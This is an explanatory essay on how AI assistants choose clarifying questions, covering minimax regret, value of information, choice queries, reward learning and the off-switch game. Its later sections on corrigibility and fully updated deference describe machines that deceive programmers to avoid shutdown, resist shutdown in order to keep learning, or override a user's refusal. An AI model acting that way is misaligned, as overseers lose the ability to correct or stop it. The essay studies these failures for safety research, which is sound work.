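All these simulated users had a fixed utility function and reported it without error. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how a question's wording affects the answer, or users who form their preferences while answering. They also note that their bound queries never let a user contradict an earlier answer. This keeps the calculation simple, but the program cannot detect a mistake.

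Suppose a user values the cheap flight at 95 and the early flight at 80, but misunderstands the first question and says the cheap flight is worth less than 50. The assistant rules out the user's true utility function, calculates a maximum regret of zero and books the early flight. The user actually loses 15, but the assistant won't find out because it has stopped asking questions.

Questions about gambles make errors of this kind more likely. In *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, Hines (2011) cites strong psychological evidence that people systematically depart from expected utility theory when they judge risks. He shows that the standard procedure can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, which describes such judgements better, and develops a compatible version.

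Some later methods tolerate a degree of error. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) chooses questions by minimax regret while allowing for inconsistent answers. In a test with 50 simulated users, it had lower worst-case regret than the earlier methods, with and without noise in the answers. However, *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) still assumes a single true utility function and no errors.

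Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked real people roughly 40 questions each about how a transplant system should balance aims such as survival and fairness. Their method assumes that each answer is right to within a margin of error. The study shows that people will answer that many questions on a serious subject. It doesn't test the minimax-regret rules, because it set out to learn each person's whole utility function, given that the set of feasible transplant policies may change.

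Computation is less of an obstacle than it was. Boutilier and colleagues' program looks for the minimax-regret car by choosing the best option against a short list of rivals, then adding the rival that would cause the most regret about that choice. It repeats these steps until no new rival would increase the maximum regret. In one run, it needed only 63 rivals out of 62 billion possible cars. Even so, the program took an average of 83 seconds to choose each question on the computers of the time, though stopping the search after five seconds produced questions that were almost as good. For sequential decisions, Regan and Boutilier found the exact calculation feasible only for small problems, but an approximation took under three seconds in the computing task.

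*RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) describes a program that avoids searching the whole set of options. It generates many possible sets of preference weights, finds a good solution for each, and uses regret-based questions to choose among those solutions. On routes through 300 cities with seven competing objectives, the program asked at most 25 questions. However, the best route may not be among the solutions it generates.

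### An option that nobody books

Minimax regret also has a defect that better computers cannot fix. Adding an option can change which of the existing options the assistant chooses, even if it does not choose the new one. In the earlier example, the user either has a deadline the next morning or has none, and the minimax choice was the early flight, with a maximum regret of 20. Suppose a charter flight becomes available that is worth 165 to a user without a deadline and −50 to a user with one.

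| | Utility, no deadline | Utility, deadline | Regret, no deadline | Regret, deadline | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight | 100 | 0 | 65 | 80 | 80 |
| Early flight | 80 | 80 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Charter flight | 165 | −50 | 0 | 130 | 130 |

The assistant now books the cheap flight, even though nothing about the cheap or early flight has changed and it rejects the charter as the riskiest of the three. Most theories of rational choice rule out such a switch by a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that minimax regret violates it.

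The new choice, the cheap flight, is hard to defend on other grounds. The charter is better than it for users without a deadline, and the early flight is better for users with one. An assistant that maximizes expected utility would book the charter if the probability of a deadline were below about 0.40 and the early flight if it were higher, so it would never book the cheap flight. A travel site could exploit the defect by listing an extreme offer it never expects to sell.

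A defender can reply that the charter is relevant because regret measures how far the user ends up from the best available option. For a user without a deadline, the charter raises the value of that option from 100 to 165. Booking the early flight now leaves such a user with a regret of 85 instead of 20, so the assistant's ignorance can do more harm.

That reply justifies asking a question better than it justifies booking the cheap flight. With a tolerance of 25, the assistant would have booked the early flight without asking. Adding the charter raises minimax regret from 20 to 80, so the assistant has to ask about the deadline. It then books the early flight if the user has a deadline and the charter if not, which is right in both cases. The defect causes harm when the user doesn't reply, or when the assistant stops asking while minimax regret is still high. A designer could use minimax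 regret to decide what to ask and a different criterion for bookings the assistant must make without an answer.

### Regret or the worst outcome

Maximin, the other well-known rule for choosing without probabilities, picks the action whose worst outcome is best. It passes the charter test because it picks the early flight whether or not the charter is available. The early flight's worst outcome is 80, compared with 0 for the cheap flight and −50 for the charter.

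But maximin can give up a large gain to avoid a trivial loss. If the charter is replaced with a flexible ticket worth 165 without a deadline and 79 with one, an assistant using maximin still books the early flight, because its worst outcome is better by a single unit of utility. An assistant using minimax regret books the flexible ticket, whose maximum regret is 1. Regan and Boutilier note more generally that minimax regret penalizes a policy only where another policy would have done better for the same user. Maximin penalizes it for outcomes that no choice could have improved.

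Maximin is also a poor guide to which questions to ask. In the original two-flight example, the assistant can guarantee 80 without asking anything. If it asks about the deadline, the worst answer is that there is one, and the best booking is then still worth 80. Maximin therefore gives the question no value, even though asking it could gain the user 20 and lowers minimax regret from 20 to 0.

Regan and Boutilier's experiments are consistent with this reasoning. In the computing task, the current-solution rule led to questions about 68% of the rewards when it was based on maximin policies, compared with 12% when it was based on minimax regret. In both tasks, the program based on minimax regret left less regret. In the random problems, it even had the better guaranteed outcome, except at the very start, although that is the quantity maximin is meant to improve. However, maximin takes much less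 computing.

### What a guarantee costs

The main argument for limiting the worst loss is that nobody may have good probabilities to use instead. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a designer can usually set plausible bounds on a user's values much more easily than a probability distribution over whole utility functions. Expected regret also cannot exceed maximum regret, whatever the probabilities are. For example, the early flight's maximum regret is 20, so its expected regret is at most 20 at any probability of a deadline. This holds only if the user's true preferences lie within the bounds.

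Some users want a limit on their worst possible loss more than a good average result. Boutilier and colleagues report that companies using software to choose suppliers objected to recommendations that were probably, but not certainly, close to the best. They did not want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds were low. A company that places one large order has no later orders to offset a bad result.

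The guarantee requires extra questions. In the random problems, Regan and Boutilier's program had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and used the rest to prove that the policy was good. Hines argues that minimax regret often overestimates the actual loss, which makes questioning longer than necessary. If nine users in ten have a deadline, the early flight has an expected regret of only 2, but its maximum regret is still 20. An assistant that tolerates a maximum regret of 10 would question all ten users to help the one who prefers the cheap flight.

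Boutilier and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches when some probabilities are available, using the probabilities to choose the questions and regret to make the final recommendation. The questions then suit the likely case, while the recommendation still limits the user's loss in an unlikely one.

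## The case for asking what improves the expected choice

When nine users in ten have a deadline and each question carries a penalty of 3, an assistant that asks only what improves the expected choice books the early flight without asking, because that flight's expected regret is only 2. This follows Dong and colleagues' rule of asking the question with the highest value minus its penalty, and acting once no question has a positive net value.

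How much such an assistant asks depends on the stakes, so nobody has to set a limit on the number of questions. With a penalty of 3 for asking, the assistant asks about the deadline when its probability *p* is between about 0.04 and 0.85. If every utility were ten times larger and the penalty were still 3, the range would widen to about 0.004 to 0.985.

The policy accepts some bad bookings. If *p* is 0.03, the assistant books the cheap flight without asking, and three users in a hundred lose 80 each. That averages 2.4 across all users, less than the 3 each would lose by being asked, so the policy works out better over hundreds of small bookings.

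### Questions about prenatal tests

The policy needs probabilities, which can come from other people's answers. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) did this in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* for a program that advised pregnant women on tests for Down's syndrome. Both tests then available raised the risk of miscarriage. The best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with the condition, yet clinicians often recommended testing to every woman over 35.

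The decision model had 108 possible outcomes, far too many to ask each patient about in detail. Chajewska and colleagues used the utilities of 51 women, recorded in an earlier study, to estimate how utilities vary from woman to woman. The program started from this distribution with each new patient. It asked the bound query with the highest value of information, updated the distribution, and repeated this until the expected loss from its recommendation was small enough.

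The researchers proved that the most valuable threshold for a bound query is the point where two courses of action are equally good. Suppose the early flight is worth 80 and the cheap flight is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. Asking whether the cheap flight is worth more than 50 gains one bit of information. But even a yes would raise the cheap flight's expected value to only 75, so the assistant books the early flight either way.

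Asking whether the cheap flight is worth more than 80 gains only 0.72 bits. One user in five says yes, and for those users the cheap flight is worth 90 on average, which is 10 more than the early one. The question therefore has a value of 2, which is also the value of perfect information, so no further question can improve the expected choice.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on women whose utilities it had not learned from. It asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendations fell short of the best by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter stopping rule, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the average loss was between 0.001 and 0.015. Some individual losses were much larger, up to 0.28 under the looser rule. The database was too small for the program to learn how a woman's utilities for different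 outcomes were related.

The questions were fairly easy to answer. People find it hardest to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble when they are almost indifferent, and the threshold in the first question was on average 0.41 from that point. To measure one utility exactly, a program has to ask questions closer and closer to the point of indifference, but this program often switched to asking about a different outcome.

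An assistant that stops only when its expected regret is small can keep asking after no question is worth asking. The expected regret equals the value of perfect information, and the available questions may provide much less. Suppose the assistant can ask only the version of the work question that never changes the booking. Its expected regret remains 8, so with a stopping threshold of 5 it would keep asking even though the answer has no value.

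Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gave each question *q* its own cost c(q), which could include the user's time and mental effort. He then treated asking and acting as moves in a single sequential problem. Leaving out his discount on later rewards, the value of holding a belief *b* is

V*(b) = max { V(b), max over q of [Σ P(y) · V*(b after y) − c(q)] }

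The first term is the value of acting now. The second is the value of asking the best question, including the benefit of any follow-up questions. The myopic policy uses V in place of V* on the right-hand side, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. It remains much more common because the full calculation is impractical for most real problems. Boutilier's own approximate program frequently got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions.

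### A shortlist that is also a question

Even the myopic policy can take a lot of computing, because the assistant has to find its best action after every possible answer to every possible question. A shortcut exists for choice queries, which ask the user to pick the best of several options, such as two flights or three draft letters. The same options could also serve as a shortlist from which the user takes their favorite.

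Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that under quite general assumptions, if the user answers accurately, the best shortlist of a given size is also a myopically best choice query of that size. This may be surprising, because a good shortlist contains things the user will probably like, while a good question seems to require options that reveal something new. Their longer paper, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), proves the result for both expected utility and minimax regret.

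Suppose there are three equally likely types of user and three options:

| Option | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3.67 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best single recommendation is C, with an expected utility of 6. If the assistant offers A and B as a shortlist, a type 1 user takes A and gets 10, a type 2 user takes B and gets 10, and a type 3 user takes A and gets 1. The average is 7.

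If the assistant offers A and B only as a question, it can give the user something else afterwards. A user who picks B must be type 2, so the assistant provides B. A user who picks A is equally likely to be type 1 or type 3. A has an expected utility of 5.5 for such a user, so the assistant provides C, which is worth 6. The average utility is then (10 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 7.33, and the question has a value of 1.33.

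The pair is therefore worth more as a question than as a shortlist. But the assistant responds to A with C and to B with B, so it could improve the shortlist by offering B and C instead. A type 2 user would then take B and the others would take C, for an average of 7.33. The pair B and C is also worth 7.33 as a question.

The general proof uses the same replacement. For a set of options *S*, let Rec(S) be its value as a shortlist and Ask(S) its value as a question:

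Rec(S) = Σ b(θ) · max over a in S of U(θ, a)

Ask(S) = Σ P(a) · V(b after a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the user picks *a*. Ask(S) is never lower than Rec(S), because the assistant can always provide the option the user picked. Let T(S) be the set that contains, for each option in *S*, the best action given that the user picked that option. After asking about *S*, the assistant chooses an action from T(S) on the user's behalf. If it offers T(S) as a shortlist instead, the user chooses from the same actions with full knowledge of their own preferences, and so does at least as well. Rec(T(S)) is therefore at least as high as Ask(S).

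If S* is the best shortlist of its size, then for any other set *S* of that size,

Ask(S*) ≥ Rec(S*) ≥ Rec(T(S)) ≥ Ask(S)

No set of that size makes a better question than S*, but a set that makes an equally good question can be a poor shortlist. In the example, all three pairs are worth 7.33 as questions, but A and B together are worth only 7 as a shortlist.

### The same result for the worst case

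For minimax regret, Viappiani and Boutilier define the regret of a whole shortlist. Setwise maximum regret is the most that a user could lose by having to choose from the shortlist instead of from everything available:

SMR(S) = max over θ in Θ of [M(θ) − max over a in S of U(θ, a)]

As before, M(θ) is the utility of the best action for a user with preferences θ, and Θ is the set of preferences still possible. A shortlist's score as a question is the minimax regret that remains after the least helpful answer. The replacement argument works the same way, except that lower scores are better. The shortlist with the lowest setwise maximum regret is therefore also the best question of its size.

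In the example, offering A and B has a setwise maximum regret of 5, because a type 3 user gets 1 instead of 6. Replacing A with C lowers the maximum regret to 4, which is also the pair's score as a question. But C alone has a maximum regret of 4, so by this standard no question about two options is worth asking. The question's value under expected utility is 1.33, because that measure also counts the more helpful answer. With all three options on the shortlist, maximum regret falls to zero.

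The best shortlist may leave out the best single recommendation. Viappiani and Boutilier adapt an example with four laptops, two of them extreme and two moderate. One extreme laptop has a very fast processor and a poor battery, and the other has the reverse. Half the users care only about speed and half only about battery life. The moderate laptops have the highest expected utility, 0.55 each, compared with 0.525 for the extreme ones. But a shortlist of the two extreme laptops has an expected utility of 1.0, because it contains the ideal laptop for each group, while a shortlist of the two moderate ones has only 0.6. An assistant that offers the two drafts it rates highest can make the same mistake, because they may be nearly identical.

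### When users pick the wrong option

The result holds exactly when the user answers accurately. Its expected-utility form also holds exactly for one simple kind of error, in which the user picks each inferior option with the same small probability. In that case, the best shortlist of at most a given size is also the best question of at most that size. This version needs "at most" because a longer shortlist gives an error-prone user more inferior options to pick by mistake.

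People are more likely to pick the worse of two options when the two are almost equally good. In the usual logistic model, the probability of picking the worse of two options whose utilities differ by *z* is 1 / (1 + e^(γz)), where a higher γ (gamma) means a more discerning user. Under this model, the best shortlist may not be the best question, but the loss from using it as one is limited. For two options, the loss is at most about 0.28/γ, a difference in utility that the user would misjudge 43% of the time.

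The actual loss can be much smaller than the limit. In one example with very noisy answers, the best pair to recommend and the best pair to ask about had no option in common. Asking about the pair that was best to recommend led to a loss of only 0.015, when the limit was 0.279. The minimax version does not account for errors in the answers.

### Asking by offering drafts

An assistant can therefore often ask a good question by offering good drafts or plans to choose from, which can work better than asking about the user's circumstances. A question with two possible answers leads to at most two different actions, and a user who can judge those actions does at least as well by choosing between them directly. For example, the more useful version of the work question is worth 2, while showing the user both flights is worth 8, because users know whether they have a deadline the next morning.

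It also lets the user stop at any point and keep what they have picked. If the assistant offers B and C, whichever one the user picks is also the one the assistant would then recommend. If it offers A and B and the user picks A, the assistant has to explain why it now recommends C, which it didn't offer.

The theorem also implies that an assistant facing a single decision doesn't need to ask about imaginary options, because the replacement step turns any choice query about them into one about real options that is at least as valuable. Mindermann and colleagues' program was preparing to choose from other lists, so it gained from asking Alice about flights she would not buy.

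However, this assumes that the user can tell which option suits them. A traveller may know about a meeting at nine but not notice that the cheap flight lands at ten. Asking about the meeting would then be safer than showing the flights. Drafts also take time to read, and the theorem doesn't account for the effort each question requires. Reading two ten-page reports can easily take more effort than answering a yes-or-no question about what the report is for.

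Adding more drafts eventually stops helping. In a simulation with 187 student flats and users whose errors followed a logistic model, the expected value of a shortlist built by one method peaked at eight options and then slowly declined.

Searching for the best shortlist instead of the best question saves a program time. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report that finding the best question among 506 options by direct calculation would take two weeks, while finding the best shortlist would take two days. Starting with a rough shortlist and repeating the replacement step until nothing changes took 0.05 seconds, though this method can settle on a shortlist that is not the best. Another fast method adds one option at a time, choosing whichever raises the shortlist's expected value most. For a pair of options, and with users who answer accurately, it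 achieves at least 75% of the best possible value. In the laptop example, it would choose one moderate and one extreme laptop, with an expected value of 0.8.

In simulations with the student flats, a program used minimax regret to choose three flats to show in each round. The program needed about 35 rounds on average to prove that its recommendation was the best, although it had usually found the best flat after about 25. Showing five flats at a time cut these figures to about 20 and 10. When the program instead showed the three flats with the lowest individual maximum regret, it needed about 50 rounds. For the first 35, it reduced minimax regret no faster than a program that showed flats at random.

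### Asking what separates two plans

A shortlist works well when the user can look at each option and judge it. That is harder when the options are long courses of action, such as everything a robot might do in a day. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing questions in such cases. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. A policy's return is the total reward it is expected to earn, usually with less weight on later rewards. In their setting, the program does not know the reward function and has to learn about it by asking an expert questions.

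The program first draws several reward functions at random from its current belief and finds a good policy for each. These are its plausibly optimal policies. From them it picks the two whose difference in return is most uncertain, and then asks the question expected to reveal most about that difference. With G(π) for the return of a policy π, H for entropy and I for information gain,

π₁, π₂ = the pair that maximizes H(G(π) − G(π′))

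q* = the question that maximizes I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q)

After each answer, the program updates its belief and repeats the process. When it has no questions left, it adopts the policy that is best for its average estimate of the reward.

The researchers illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can take only four steps and doesn't know how much the person likes each of four foods. Two routes could plausibly be optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the person's ratings of those two foods cannot affect the choice of route. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A program that tried to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

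This method measures information gain about the choice between two policies, not about the user's preferences in general, so the case for information gain and the case for better decisions are not strictly opposed. Lindner and colleagues considered measuring information about which policy is best, but rejected this because the program would have to track a probability for every possible policy and would waste questions on distinguishing policies with almost the same return.

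In the main experiments, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, while a simulated expert rated short clips of movement. The figures below show the average regret of the learned policy after 20 ratings:

| How the program chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
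| Information gain about the difference between two policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

In a test with a robot in a corridor, questions chosen to reveal the whole reward function did no better than random ones because they covered the entire corridor. Information Directed Reward Learning first asked about clips from near the start, where the robot's early policies kept it, then asked about other places as the policies improved. It found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall.

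Its advantage was smaller in other tests. In a simple driving simulation, it did only slightly better than ordinary information gain. On a set of eight standard control tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questioning on a few. It also took about 40 hours to run on the corridor tasks, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Computing its plausible policies only once cut the running time to 10 to 20 hours but raised the regret to 7.6 and 12, still lower than with the other methods.

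The method still doesn't measure the value of information exactly. Suppose the difference in return between two policies follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Learning the true difference would raise the expected return by about 4. If the mean were 20, the better policy would be fairly clear, and learning the difference would raise the expected return by less than 0.1. The entropy is the same in both cases, so the method gives both pairs of policies the same priority as long as all the policies remain plausible. But it also gives credit for an answer that reduces uncertainty about the difference without yet changing the choice, which adds nothing to the myopic value of information.

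Lindner and colleagues presented their method as an addition to existing ones and warned that a reward model learned for one environment might not work well in others. In 2026, Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues described language-model assistants that estimate the value of information directly.

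## The case for asking permission whatever the answer is expected to be

An assistant designed only to reduce regret will often leave decisions to its user, even without a separate rule about permission. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved this for a person's decision about whether to let a machine carry on. If the result held in general, developers would only have to make an assistant suitably unsure of what its user wants, and it would ask before doing anything the user might object to. The case for a separate permission rule starts from the conditions under which the result fails.

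### The off-switch game

A machine is considering an action that has utility U for a human. The human can tell whether the action is good, while the machine has only a probability distribution over U. This makes it an assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows. The machine moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U.
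- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. Without waiting, the machine can only pick the option that looks better on average. The gain from waiting is therefore

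Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from asking equals the expected regret of whichever choice looks better without asking, acting or stopping. The human's decision is worth as much as perfect information because it reveals the only fact the machine needs, whether U is above or below zero. The gain is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and stopping is worth 0. If the machine waits for permission, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once.

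Waiting brings a gain only if the human's choice is related to U. If the machine's power failed at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 instead of 2, and the machine would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the machine has to treat the off switch as evidence about what the human wants.

### When the human can be wrong

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

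0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which beats the 2 from acting only while *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the action has a probability *p* above one half of being good, with the same stakes of 10 either way, deferring pays only while *e* is below 1 − p. The human has to be wrong less often than the machine would be if it acted alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They also study a logistic model of human error, in which the human allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the human and a higher β (beta) means more errors. With stakes of 10 and a β of 10, the human errs 27% of the time, so the machine in the example should still wait. With a β of 30, the human errs 42% of the time and the machine should act.

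If the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting has a simple form:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and a correction is when the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of a human who responds to what is at stake, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is what the machine would lose if the same number of corrections came at random.

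A perfectly rational human can also choose badly because they lack a fact. A user who has not heard that an airline has gone bankrupt may refuse to let an assistant rebook a flight. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops earlier theory's assumption that the human knows everything the machine does, and finds that a machine sometimes does best to avoid being switched off, even by a perfectly rational human. The assistant can tell its user about a bankruptcy in one sentence, but it may not be able to explain everything it has learned from a thousand pages of records.

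A designer might try to make a machine defer to the human by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the machine gets a noisy signal of what the human wants. The extra uncertainty strengthened the machine's reason to wait, but it also made the machine worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

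### Confidence removes the reason to ask

The gain from deferring shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.6 to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9. The gain is then only 0.1, so a penalty of 0.2 for bothering the user is enough to make the assistant act without asking. Even without that penalty, asking would help only if the user were wrong less than 1% of the time.

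An assistant that scores questions by information gain has little more reason to ask, since only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain. Under minimax regret, acting without asking has a maximum regret of 10 as long as the bad outcome is possible, and a reliable answer would reduce that to zero. But this reason to ask also disappears once the assistant rules out the bad outcome.

An assistant that has learned which seats its user likes can reasonably stop asking about seats, and the same is true of many other decisions. Not asking is harder to accept when the action is charging the user's card. An assistant that is 99% sure of the user's approval would still make about one purchase in a hundred that the user would have refused. A defender of expected regret would accept this, like the occasional bad booking, because asking every time would be worse for the user overall.

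That defence relies on a probability the user cannot check. An assistant that believes the figure is 0.99 when it is really 0.7 skips the question for the same reason as one whose estimate of 0.99 is correct.

The difference is starker once the user has objected. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that an action is good, and believes that this user misjudges such actions 5% of the time. The user notices what is happening and says no. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is good falls to

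(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84

Carrying on still has an expected utility of about 6.8, compared with 0 for stopping. An assistant that treats the "no" only as evidence therefore carries on. This can't happen in the off-switch game, because the human's decision is final once the machine has chosen to wait. In a real conversation, the user's "no" is final only if the assistant is designed to treat it that way.

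### Corrigibility

Researchers use the word "corrigible" for a machine that accepts correction even when its own calculations favour carrying on. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define it by at least four requirements:

1. The machine tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault.
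4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The ban on manipulation matters for clarifying questions because an assistant can ask permission in a way that makes one answer more likely. "Shall I secure this fare before it disappears?" is more likely to get a yes than "Do you want to spend £400 on this?"

A machine's incentive to steer people is hard to remove by adjusting its rewards. Suppose a machine scores 10 for finishing its task and 4 for shutting down when told to, and its programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. If it leaves them alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If deceiving them lowers its task score by 1 point and cuts the probability of shutdown to 0.1, its expected score from deception is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5.

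Raising the score for shutdown to 16 gives the machine the opposite incentive, to get itself shut down. Leaving the programmers alone is then worth 13. Alarming them into pressing the button with probability 0.9, which again takes 1 point off the task score, is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 16 = 15.3. Soares and colleagues proved that these two incentives appear in general when the shutdown score is too low or too high. If it equals the best score available from the task, here 10, the machine gains nothing by influencing whether its programmers press the button.

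Such a machine is indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to meet the third requirement, which is to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they examined met all their requirements. Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, describes the target as an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause this, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

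Uncertainty about its goal does not guarantee that a machine will accept correction. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine built to maximize people's internal satisfaction but unsure what satisfies them. It would have good reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being turned off by people who wanted it to stop drugging them. It might ask excellent clarifying questions about what satisfies people, but none would address whether the programmers had given it the right goal.

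### The problem of fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about the goal. If the machine had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a co-author of the corrigibility paper, made this into a general objection. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates it with a machine that believes one of three utility functions is true. When the machine begins to pursue the first, its programmers move toward the shutdown button, so it infers that the first was wrong and the other two are equally likely.

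Suppose a compromise between the remaining two would score 50 whichever is true. The programmers know which is true and would score 70 by that standard if the machine shut down and left them to act alone. Shutting down is then better than compromising, even though the programmers are less capable than the machine. So far, this is the same as the off-switch argument.

But the machine could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is true, and then pursue that one. If this plan would score 95, it beats shutting down. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has learned anything more. The argument applies only to machines that could carry out such a plan, which a flight-booking program could not.

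Arbital explains why making the machine believe that it can never learn the true function from people's behaviour would not block the plan. The machine defers only because it expects people to act in ways that suit the true function, and if they do, it can learn the function by watching them.

If the machine's final beliefs are right, its resistance leads to an outcome that people would value highly, although they no longer control it. The danger is that those beliefs are wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute, illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks what their favourite colour is. This question is ideal by the standard of expected regret, because the answer determines what the machine does next, but the machine still disregards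 people's objection to paperclips.

### What defenders of assistance games reply

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the off-switch paper, answered these arguments in an exchange with Yudkowsky, reported in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He objected that the paperclip machine must have started by assigning zero probability to everything people really want, which a sensible designer would avoid. He added that if the machine's final estimate were only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would still be far better off than through their own efforts.

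Russell also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action people might object to, for example if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. A machine that is unsure whether people would allow this action should announce it too, and wait.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of getting it, and may still be far from the truth at that point. He expects this of any learning rule anyone now knows how to write. An assistant that asks only questions with a positive net value follows the same stopping rule, though Yudkowsky is describing a much more powerful machine. The dispute is largely about whether the machine can end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence will correct.

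Rohin Shah and colleagues made a more practical case in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Many systems first learn a reward function and then pursue it as if it were settled. An advantage of an assistance game is that one policy does both, so the machine can keep learning while it acts and ask about a preference when it becomes relevant.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, have since developed the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. They measure performance by "assistance regret", which is how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight. The two can do well together, and so have low assistance regret, even if the assistant would have ignored an order to stop.

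Russell's replies weaken the claim that an uncertain machine will generally resist its users, but they do much less to address the case of a confident machine. By his own account, a machine that is certain of what the human will decide is indifferent between announcing an action and taking it. Any drawback to asking would then lead it to act without asking.

### Asking for authority

An assistant can ask a question to get information or to get permission, and the same question often does both. "Shall I book the £400 flight?" may be a way to find out whether the user likes that flight, or a request for permission to spend the money. An assistant that already knows the user likes the flight may still lack permission to book it.

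Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, build this distinction into a model of assistants that can offer help or act without being told to. The assistant updates its belief about the user's goals, needs and willingness to be interrupted after everything the user does. It separately keeps a permission ledger, which lists what the user has authorized, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal of consent can alter the ledger.

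A user who has accepted ten suggestions in a row will probably accept the eleventh, but that does not mean the user has authorized it. Tang and colleagues stress that a missing permission cannot simply be weighed against an action's benefits, since a large enough benefit would then outweigh it. When the assistant does not know whether it has authority, it must not act, but it may ask. Even an authorized action must pass a separate test, which limits the probability of severe harm.

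Permission changes what a question is worth. In the off-switch formula, the alternative to asking was the better of acting and stopping. Without authority to act, the only alternative is to stop, which is worth 0. The value of the question is then

E[max(U, 0)] − 0

With stakes of 10 either way and a user who answers accurately, the figures are these:

| Probability that the user would approve | Value of the question as information | Value of the question as a request for authority |
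|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 10 |

As an assistant becomes more confident that the user will say yes, it expects to learn less from asking but is more likely to get permission. An assistant that is certain of a yes should still ask, because the answer allows it to do something useful that it was not allowed to do before. It can therefore follow a rule about permission and still choose its questions by expected value. If asking is more trouble than the action is worth, it drops the action.

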